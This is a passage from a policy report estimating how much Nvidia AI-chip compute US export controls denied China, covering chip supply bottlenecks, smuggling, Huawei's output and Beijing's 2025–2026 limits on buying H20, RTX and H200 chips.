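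| Assumption about early 2025 | Spending, February 2025 to January 2026 | Compute that year (H100e) | Two-year total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orders covered a full year | $15 billion | 690,000 | 1.1 million |
| Spending stayed at its estimated late-2024 pace | $22 billion | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
| There was no pull-forward | $30 billion | 1.4 million | 1.8 million |

The top estimate is the least likely, because buyers expected a ban and asked for a year's supply within a few months. Nvidia was much more optimistic about the market. Kress said in May 2025 that China's market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion. But Nvidia was arguing against the controls when it made this forecast, and the figure may include sales by Huawei and other competitors.

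H20 orders also leave out spending on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100e in 2024, when the H20 was legally available almost all year. Most of those purchases were additional demand for better chips, and including them raises the range to 1.3–2.0 million H100e.

Another 480,000 H100e of smuggled chips arrived in 2025. Adding all of them would raise the top of the range to about 2.5 million, but would count some demand twice, because companies bought some smuggled chips to replace H20s that Nvidia could not deliver. The range of 1.3 million to 2.0 million is therefore the safer estimate of what Chinese companies would have ordered from Nvidia in 2024 and 2025. It equals 13% to 20% of the 9.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips that IFP counts for those years, which is also the share that best fits the sales evidence. It would be a smaller share of all AI chips,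 which include those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

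## Whether the extra chips would have existed

AI chips were scarce in 2024 and 2025. To fill the extra Chinese orders, Nvidia would have had to make more chips or sell fewer to other customers.

### Packaging and memory

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS). The number of finished chips is limited by whichever is scarcest, the processor dies, the HBM or the packaging capacity.

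All three have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but the worst shortage has shifted from packaging to memory. During TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), an analyst said that customers were queuing for capacity to make AI accelerators and asked specifically about packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was still the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Memory then became the tighter limit, and by the second half of 2025 the four companies were using almost all the world's HBM, partly because newer chips need more of it.

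Memory has remained the worst shortage in 2026, but *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that packaging and TSMC's most advanced wafers were also still short. SK Hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply, and that it had in effect sold its output through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company had a reason to sound confident, because its shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year. But *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) also reports that the company's operating profit was 80% of its revenue that quarter, which would be hard to achieve if buyers could get enough memory elsewhere.

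Processor wafers were less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and other products, and a company that wanted more wafers for AI chips could outbid a phone maker. Making 26% more AI chips that year would have taken only about another 3% of the world's advanced wafers.

TSMC can expand packaging capacity faster than it can build new wafer factories. Its packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional factory for 3-nanometer chips that will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

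### When a new buyer arrives

Suppose chipmakers plan to make 100 chips, and a new buyer wants 26. If supply is elastic, they make 126, so the new buyer gets about 21% of the total and everyone else still gets 100. If supply is inelastic, output stays at 100 and the 26 chips come from other buyers, who are left with 74. IFP's scenarios for 2026 use both cases.

If Chinese companies would have received every chip they ordered, China's compute shortfall is the same whether or not chip supply could have grown to meet their demand. The gap between the United States and China is much more sensitive to supply, because if production could not have grown much, more chips for China would have meant fewer for the United States.

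They might not, because prices usually rise when buyers compete for a fixed supply. Suppose that each chip costs $1 at first, that the other buyers have $100 to spend and that the new buyer has $26:

| | Output | Price | New buyer gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic supply | 126 | $1.00 | 26 | 100 |
| Output rises by 10% | 110 | $1.15 | 23 | 87 |
| Fixed output, higher price | 100 | $1.26 | 21 | 79 |
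| Fixed output, same price, new buyer served first | 100 | $1.00 | 26 | 74 |

With fixed budgets, the new buyer's share is 21% whether or not supply responds, but the number of chips it gets falls from 26 to 21 if supply does not respond. The actual market has probably been somewhere between these two cases. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites reports that some of TSMC's customers were offering double the usual price to secure supply. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because each chip contained more memory.

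If Nvidia keeps its prices low, buyers have to wait for chips. How long each buyer waits depends on how early it reserved and which customers Nvidia prefers to serve. Large customers typically discuss capacity with TSMC two to three years before production, according to IFP. Nvidia would have had more reason to reserve capacity for China if it could have counted on selling there.

### How much extra production China would have needed

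Chinese companies were already using a good deal of the scarce manufacturing capacity, because the chips that Nvidia weakened for China took about as much work to make as its better ones. The H800 was an H100 with slower links to other chips. The H20 was a degraded H200, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank. The H200 has six stacks of memory, so an H20 presumably needed about as much memory and packaging, while delivering 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance.

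Nvidia made about 1 million H20s in 2024. Chinese companies could have bought about 440,000 H100s with the money they spent on H20s, and those H100s would have needed less than half as much packaging and memory. The packaging shortage of 2024 would therefore not have prevented these purchases. Nvidia could have supplied China with twice as much computing power and still had capacity left for other customers. Not every H20 could have been an H100, since Nvidia can sell a partly faulty die as a slower chip, but this doesn't affect memory and packaging, which were scarcer than wafers.

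The same comparison is closer for 2025. The more likely estimates of Chinese demand, 690,000 to 1.0 million H100e, equal about 280,000 to 400,000 B200s. Each B200 uses eight stacks of memory, so these would have needed 2.2 million to 3.2 million stacks. The H20s that Nvidia sold between late January and April 2025 contained about 2.3 million. Most of the necessary production capacity existed, although Nvidia could not simply have moved parts from H20s to B200s, because the two chips use different generations of memory and a B200 needs a larger package.

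Nvidia also had unsold chips. IFP cites a report that Nvidia held 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Those chips alone would have covered the lower estimate of China's demand for the year, if Chinese companies had been willing to buy H200s when Blackwells were available.

Even if output had been fixed in 2025, the effect on China would have been modest. Chinese companies would have spent about $15 billion to $22 billion on Nvidia chips instead of the $4.6 billion they spent on H20s before the ban. This extra spending is 6% to 11% of Nvidia's revenue from data center chips that year. If prices had risen by the same percentage, Chinese companies would have received 6% to 10% fewer chips.

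Limited supply is therefore a weak reason to lower the estimate of Chinese orders in 2024 and 2025, which is 1.3 million to 2.0 million H100e. It is a stronger reason to doubt the projection that China would have received 26% of world output, or 2.6 million H100e over those two years, because Nvidia would have had to supply far more Blackwells.

### H200 production in 2026

The shortage was much worse in 2026, when the US began to license H200 sales. IFP concluded in March that supply was almost completely inelastic, and that making new H200s for China would almost certainly reduce the number of better chips for American customers.

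IFP's calculation starts from memory. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory stack, and Nvidia decides which chip gets it. An H200 takes six stacks and a B200 takes eight, so 100,000 new H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. IFP credits a B200 with about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H200:

*compute lost elsewhere ÷ compute gained by China = 0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7*

At that rate, Nvidia could have made up to about 190,000 B200s for other customers instead of the 250,000 H200s it made for China between January and early March. Nvidia's behavior supports the idea of a trade-off. When Beijing delayed import approvals in March, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and used the capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips. It restarted H200 production a few weeks later.

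The 1.7 figure is a maximum because IFP assumes that memory limits chip production and that memory supply can't grow. A B200 has two processor dies and an H200 has one. If wafers were the limit instead, each H200 would displace only about half a B200, and the compute lost elsewhere would be about 1.1 times China's gain. Chipmakers can also shift memory from other products. According to IFP, Nvidia reportedly canceled its new gaming chips for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones.

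For chips already in stock, however, IFP found only weak public evidence that selling them to China would deprive American customers, who had mostly moved on to Blackwells. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers in the US were asking, so some American companies might have wanted the chips at the Chinese price.

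These results don't carry over directly to a world without controls. IFP studied a sudden order for an old chip during a shortage. Without controls, Chinese companies would have been ordering chips all along, and suppliers could have planned for that demand. By 2025, these companies would also have been buying mostly Blackwells, so each B200 sold to China would have reduced the supply for other customers by at most one B200.

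### If China could have bought chipmaking equipment

Chris Miller argues in AI Frontiers that China would have made far more chips itself if there had also been no controls on chipmaking equipment. His argument depends on China having access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure.

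In Miller's account, SMIC would have bought many more EUV machines, received more public money from Beijing, and then probably become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. He also expects that Western rivals would have invested less, because Chinese competition would have lowered their profits.

The first step is sound, but it concerns an earlier period than the rest of this comparison. The Dutch decision came three years before the October 2022 rule, so removing only the 2022 controls would not have given SMIC an EUV machine. Including EUV in the estimate means assuming there had been no American campaign at all since 2018.

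It is less certain how much EUV machines would have helped SMIC by now. SMIC can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV, but fewer than half of them work, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. Its 5-nanometer process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may work, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). EUV would have helped with both cost and yield, but SMIC would still have needed years to reach volume production with it. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021, and in July 2023 it did not expect production there until 2025. On a similar schedule, an EUV factory that SMIC started in 2019 would have opened around 2023, and SMIC would have been using the technology for the first time.

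SMIC could also have overtaken Samsung and Intel to take second place while making only a small fraction of what TSMC makes. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, and all other companies share the remaining 10%, even though Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines freely.

Beijing would probably have supported SMIC in any case. FDD (2025), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the US semiconductor controls. But SMIC would have had fewer customers. Huawei became one of its most important clients after the US cut off Huawei's access to TSMC, and would otherwise have had little reason to move its best chips to a worse manufacturer.

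The claim about Western investment is the weakest. Miller bases it on the market for older kinds of chips, where Chinese factories have expanded freely. The claim could have applied to advanced chips before the AI boom, when demand was less certain, but it is hard to believe for the years since, because customers have wanted far more advanced chips than TSMC can make. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometer wafers was three times the company's capacity.

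Memory may have mattered more than EUV. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), concluded that HBM had become the main limit on Huawei's output and that SMIC could already make enough processor dies. It estimated that with enough memory Huawei would have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. The extra 370,000 chips would equal about 285,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs.

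One estimate for 2026 is more than 5 million chips without the controls, against 300,000 with them, but the higher figure is an estimate of how many dies China could make. Each Huawei 910C also needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 5 million would need about 40 million stacks. That is as many as 5 million Nvidia B200s would use, and the world had installed only about 3.1 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for memory that was already sold out.

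### What Chinese designers could have made at TSMC

Access to TSMC would have helped Chinese chip designers sooner than access to EUV machines. The best evidence is the BR100, which the Chinese company Biren announced in 2022. On paper it performed 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than an H100. Biren never produced it in large numbers because US rules stopped TSMC from making it.

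Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in violation of the export controls. They also believe that Huawei had a server processor made with TSMC's 5-nanometer process, a generation ahead of the one used for its AI chips. With legal access, Huawei could presumably have used the 5-nanometer process for AI chips too.

Through 2025, legal access to TSMC would mainly have changed whose chips Chinese companies bought, rather than how much compute they had. Chinese designs need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's, and Chinese companies would have bought either kind of chip from the same budgets. Blablová and Rahman found that a Huawei 910B had about a third of an H100's performance for about a third of its launch price, so choosing Huawei would not have bought much more compute for the same money.

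### Huawei's actual output

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The two-year total of 1.3 million is close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.25 million. Official American estimates were much lower, and the Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips.

Most of these chips depended on foreign parts. A 910B contains one processor die and a 910C contains two, so the 1.3 million chips needed about 2 million dies. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough for all of them. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies, while Patel and colleagues think it made a growing share. Huawei also relied on about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks to China in the month after the US announced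 memory controls in December 2024 and before it enforced them.

Patel and colleagues expected both stockpiles to run out by mid-2026. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker, so forecasts for 2026 are as low as 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

McGuire compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's in total computing power:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
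| Huawei's chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1% by 2027. McGuire calls the high case very aggressive, but its figure for 2025 is almost exactly what Patel and colleagues estimated. He seems to have misread their study, because he cites their forecast of up to 300,000 chips in 2026 as a forecast for 2025.

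Measured by 8-bit speed, Huawei did slightly better in 2025. The 805,000 chips equal about 550,000 H100e, or 8% of the 7.3 million H100e that IFP counted for Nvidia's Blackwells. Huawei does seem to have fallen further behind since then. If it makes 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, they will equal about 2% of the output that IFP forecast for Nvidia. Even 1 million would equal only 7%. Both percentages may be too high, because Nvidia has been growing faster than IFP assumed.

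In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next major chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei has also developed its own memory, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). This memory could raise output above a forecast that counted only CXMT's memory, but the Ascend 960 will not be on sale until 2027.

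### Chinese chips that Nvidia's would have replaced

The realized stock includes about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies bought some of these only because they couldn't get Nvidia's, so the counterfactual stock wouldn't include them. A comparison that adds Nvidia chips to the counterfactual stock without subtracting these substitutes overstates the shortfall.

Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. Analysts now expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of it, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware). The controls explain only part of that reversal. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also points to Beijing's push for self-reliance, and Chinese chips have improved a great deal since 2022.

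Developers' choices suggest they preferred Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. They would have had less reason to divide the work this way if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

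The number of displaced chips depends on the share that Chinese chipmakers would have held in an open market. The table combines two possible shares with the estimate that Chinese companies would have bought 1.3 million to 2.0 million H100e from Nvidia:

| Chinese chipmakers' share of compute sold | Chinese-made chips still bought (H100e) | Chinese-made chips displaced (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140,000 to 220,000 | 680,000 to 760,000 |
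| 25% | 430,000 to 670,000 | 240,000 to 470,000 |

A 10% share is probably too low, because that was the most Nvidia's rivals together held before the controls, and state-owned buyers would have favored Chinese chips even without them. A 25% share would have been a large gain against Nvidia, which had better software and more chips to sell. A share between the two comes to about half a million H100e, more than half of the Chinese-made compute in the actual stock.

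The buyers of those displaced chips would have had money left to spend. A 910B cost about $16,000, or more than $40,000 per H100e, while Nvidia's chips cost about $30,000 per H100e in 2024 and $22,000 in 2025. The money that bought 100,000 H100e of 910Bs could have bought roughly 140,000 to 190,000 H100e from Nvidia. The estimate based on H20 orders doesn't include this money, so it may be too low.

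## Beijing's limits on buying American chips

Without the controls, Chinese chipmakers' market share would have depended partly on their own government. Beijing can help them with funding or by restricting what their customers buy from abroad, and until 2024 it relied mostly on funding. In 2026 it kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips out of mainland China after the US had agreed to their sale.

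### Support for Chinese chips before 2022

China's government wanted a strong domestic chip industry long before the US restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for chipmakers, which raised more than RMB 130 billion in its first round. Its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, published in 2015, set targets for replacing foreign components, and its 2017 national AI plan listed AI chips among the technologies to develop.

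The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that Beijing had ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years. But the order covered office equipment, not the data centers of private internet companies.

Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, or 95% according to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Even a hedge fund, High-Flyer, could buy thousands of A100s. Chinese chipmakers had plenty of official support at the time but few large customers.

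### Pressure on buyers in 2024 and 2025

Beijing's first pressure on private buyers was mild. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were encouraging companies to choose Chinese AI chips over the H20. H20 sales kept rising anyway, and the largest internet companies rushed to buy more in early 2025.

The pressure increased sharply that summer, just after the US said it would allow H20 sales again. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. According to *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary, Chinese authorities then told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings also writes that Nvidia sold no H20s after the US reversal, but Nvidia's accounts show about $60 million in sales.

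The $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that Nvidia had hoped to ship in the following quarter would have supplied only about 25,000 to 63,000 H100e. China therefore gave up little training capacity by refusing the H20, though it gave up more inference capacity.

Nvidia's next product for China was the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card with reduced performance. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering it. Some of them had planned to buy tens of thousands.

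The RTX Pro 6000D's poor sales have another possible explanation besides Beijing's order. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, cites Reuters sources who said Chinese companies showed little interest in the card because they hoped the US would allow stronger ones. Both explanations may be true of different companies, so counting every unsold card as one that Beijing blocked would be a mistake.

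Beijing set a firmer rule for state-funded data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data center projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on the others case by case. Reuters added that most Chinese data centers had received some state money, but that it was unclear which projects the rule covered. If Beijing applied the rule broadly, it would affect many more builders than the local governments and state-owned firms behind many of the country's idle data centers.

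### The H200 in 2026

The US decision to allow H200 sales to China is the closest thing to a test of what Chinese companies would buy if the US let them. According to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the H200 was the first full-strength Nvidia data center chip that the US had allowed China to buy since 2022, and it was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's 910C.

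Phillips-Robins writes that Alibaba and Tencent were soon pressing their government for access to the H200, and Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026. At about $27,000 each, those orders would have cost about $54 billion, more than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together spent on all long-lived assets in 2025. Some of the orders were probably attempts to get a place in line.

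Beijing was reluctant from the start. The day after President Trump announced the sales, the *Financial Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering asking buyers to explain why Huawei's chips would not meet their needs.

The US licensing policy of January 2026 capped exports at half of US sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cap at about 890,000 chips, counting both the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. It estimates that these chips would increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The 250% seems to refer to the compute China would add in 2026, not its whole stock, because an extra 890,000 H100 equivalents is about 280% of the 320,000 that China was expected to acquire that year without H200s, but only about 45% of the 2 million it already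 held.

The US licensed nearly as many chips as its cap allowed. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. About ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy H200s.

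According to Brookings, none of the Chinese companies that had ordered H200s had received any by mid-May. Trump said that China had not bought the chips "because they chose not to. They want to try and develop their own." This fairly describes Beijing's position, but not that of the companies, which were waiting for permission to import the chips they had ordered.

Beijing loosened its limits slightly in July. It told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to a report by The Information described in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000 chips. They were meant for training, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who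 saw the change as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training compute, not a retreat from self-sufficiency.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress on July 14 that the quantity of Nvidia H200 chips shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase. The US licenses reportedly allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

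Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for 600,000 H200s, Tom's Hardware reports. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That is nearly half the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

In early November about 600,000 chips were still in Hong Kong, although small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries, according to the Reuters article that AsiaOne republished.

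Those chips equal 600,000 H100e. By ChinaTalk's count, that is 30% more than all the compute China had legally imported from foreign chipmakers by the end of 2025. China had imported more than three times as many chips, mostly H20s, so the comparison holds only for compute.

The table compares the figures at each stage.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | More than 2 million |
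| Estimated US cap, including AMD chips | About 890,000 |
| US licenses through May 2026, including AMD chips | More than 879,000 |
| In Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales from late July to October 25, at $27,000 per chip | About 90,000 |
| Known deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 to each of several companies |

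The US cap would have prevented Chinese companies from getting all the chips they ordered. But Beijing's limit was much lower, so it determined how many chips arrived, and no more H200s would have entered the mainland if the US had doubled its cap in October.

The estimate of 90,000 comes from the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported in licensed sales of Hopper data center products to China that quarter. Selling all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have brought in about $16 billion, and Nvidia had hardly shipped any before July, so it probably still owned most of the stock. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s made mainly for Chinese customers.

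Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as a decision to stop testing Washington's patience. Nvidia had just created a board committee on national security and export controls, and the US had announced its new rule on overseas data centers the day before. But unsold chips are enough to explain the halt, since at the previous quarter's pace Nvidia would have needed more than a year and a half to sell 600,000 H200s in China. By early December, there was no public sign that shipments had resumed or that Beijing had released the stock.

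### What the companies wanted

Prices inside China show that the companies still wanted American chips. By the end of October, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than RMB 6 million (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At the licensed price, the eight chips would have cost about $216,000. More expensive memory and other parts explain some of the increase, but buyers probably wouldn't pay so much if Chinese chips could do the same work.

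Internet companies also have a commercial reason to avoid depending on Huawei. Brookings points out that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI services.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have most recently ordered a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card. They ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, or more than $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another republished Reuters report. The US allows exports of this card, which is designed for professional workstations. The companies plan to use it mainly for inference.

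The $35 billion greatly overstates what the three companies will spend. Nvidia has told partners that they may receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and a company that expects to get a tenth of its order has a reason to order more than it needs. If Nvidia fills 10% of the three companies' orders, they will get about 300,000 cards for $3.4 billion. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in early 2027, so Beijing still has time to block them, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D.

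### Whether the controls caused Beijing's policy

Beijing's reasons for restricting these purchases matter for the counterfactual. If it would have kept Nvidia out even without the US export controls, Chinese companies would have had less compute in that scenario than their orders and budgets suggest. If it acted because of the controls, the chips in Hong Kong are an indirect effect of American policy, and Beijing would not have imposed the same restrictions without the controls.

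Phillips-Robins supports the view that Beijing would have favored Chinese chips even without US export controls. He notes that China's strategy of replacing foreign technology began long before the US restricted AI chips. Beijing also kept its restrictions when the US loosened its own, which would be odd if it were only responding to a lack of access to American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

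Beijing has protected a domestic company from American competitors before, without a US export ban to prompt it. In the early 2000s, it refused to let Visa and Mastercard process domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the Chinese company UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not get a license until 2020 or process its first domestic payment until 2024, and Visa is still waiting.

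Brookings describes this case but argues that Beijing is excluding American chips mainly because Chinese officials no longer consider the suppliers reliable. After the US banned the H20 and then allowed it again within months, officials could reasonably expect the US to cut off the H200 too if Chinese companies built competitive models on it. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who says that large purchases would bring back dependence on a platform that Washington has repeatedly shown it will restrict.

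Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the US wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this contributed to the campaign against the H20.

China's policy before 2022 supports the Brookings explanation. Beijing already had its chip fund, its industrial plans and its goal of self-sufficiency, yet it let Nvidia take nearly the whole market. Wanting a domestic industry had therefore not been enough to make it block Nvidia. The comparison with payment cards fails here because Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out from the beginning.

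After the US imposed export controls in October 2022, Beijing let companies spend billions of dollars on A800s, H800s and H20s for more than two and a half years before limiting such purchases. Unreliable supply gives buyers a reason to look elsewhere only if they have an alternative, and Huawei did not produce 910Cs in large volumes until 2025.

The controls also made Chinese chips look better. According to the *Financial Times*, regulators decided to block the RTX Pro 6000D after concluding that Chinese processors matched or beat the Nvidia chips that the US allowed China to buy. They were comparing Huawei's best chips with products that Nvidia had weakened. Without the controls, the alternative in 2025 would have been Nvidia's B200, which has more than three times the 8-bit speed of Huawei's 910C. Blocking the B200 would have hurt Chinese developers much more.

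Without the chip controls, Beijing would still have had some reason to distrust the US as a supplier. The US began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, which is where Brookings starts its account. But Beijing still let internet companies buy A100s after that, so the action against Huawei evidently was not enough to make it block those purchases.

The controls therefore probably caused most of the restrictions on private internet companies, at least through 2025. Beijing could more plausibly have adopted the rule for state-funded data centers without the controls, since it was already replacing foreign computers in government offices. The effect of the controls after 2025 is less certain, because Beijing might have started to protect Chinese chipmakers even from a reliable supplier if their chips had become good enough, as it did with UnionPay.

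Some of Brookings' own arguments also support this view. Brookings suggests that Chinese officials care more about building a chip industry than about having the best AI models this year, and that they value spreading AI through the economy more than leading in benchmarks. Neither motive depends on the export controls. Its conclusion that American companies have no prospect of regaining their old position is plausible, but its claim that they have zero market share was soon out of date, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips within five months of the paper's publication.

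### How far the H200 resembles an open market

Without the controls, many of the Chinese companies that ordered H200s would have been buying newer chips in 2026. The H200 went on sale in 2024 and, at $27,000, costs more per H100e than a B300 does outside China. The US also charged a 25% tariff on the H200s, which passed through the United States on their way to China.

The licenses were also a poor basis for long-term plans. Phillips-Robins notes that American officials can set the number of chips and an expiry date, and can revoke a license at any time. A company choosing chips for the next five years would have had to consider whether it could buy more of them in the second year, and Beijing had to consider the same risk for the whole country. Its refusal of several hundred thousand older chips on these terms is weak evidence of whether it would have refused Blackwells that anyone could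 order.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. Technopolis News reports that leading Chinese models show signs of training on Blackwell hardware, possibly in data centers outside China. Renting abroad made it easier for Beijing to leave the H200s in Hong Kong. That could change in 2027 if the new US rule cuts off much of the rented compute.

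## Dividing the shortfall among controls, money, supply and Chinese policy

The estimate of how much compute the controls denied China depends most on whether it includes rented chips. The calculation below is original to this report. It combines figures that ChinaTalk, Epoch AI and IFP produced separately and for different purposes, so an error in any of them would affect the result.

### Subtracting the substitutes

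At a 20% share of world output, Chinese companies would have bought 2.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips through 2025. At 26%, they would have bought 2.8 million. Subtracting what they obtained under the controls leaves the shortfall:

| Step | Subtracted (H100e) | Left over (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected purchases at a 20% to 26% share | | 2.2 to 2.8 million |
| Legal purchases since October 2022 | 0.40 million | 1.8 to 2.4 million |
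| Smuggled chips | 0.45 to 0.66 million | 1.1 to 2.0 million |
| Compute used remotely | 1.0 million | 0.1 to 0.9 million |

ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases is 0.46 million, but about 0.06 million of that is chips companies bought before October 2022 and would have had with or without the controls. Subtracting the full 0.46 million would lower every later figure by about 0.06 million.

Subtracting the smuggled chips leaves a shortfall in held compute of 1.1 to 2.0 million H100e. The shortfall in used compute, shown in the last row, is much smaller because Chinese companies use about a million H100e in other countries.

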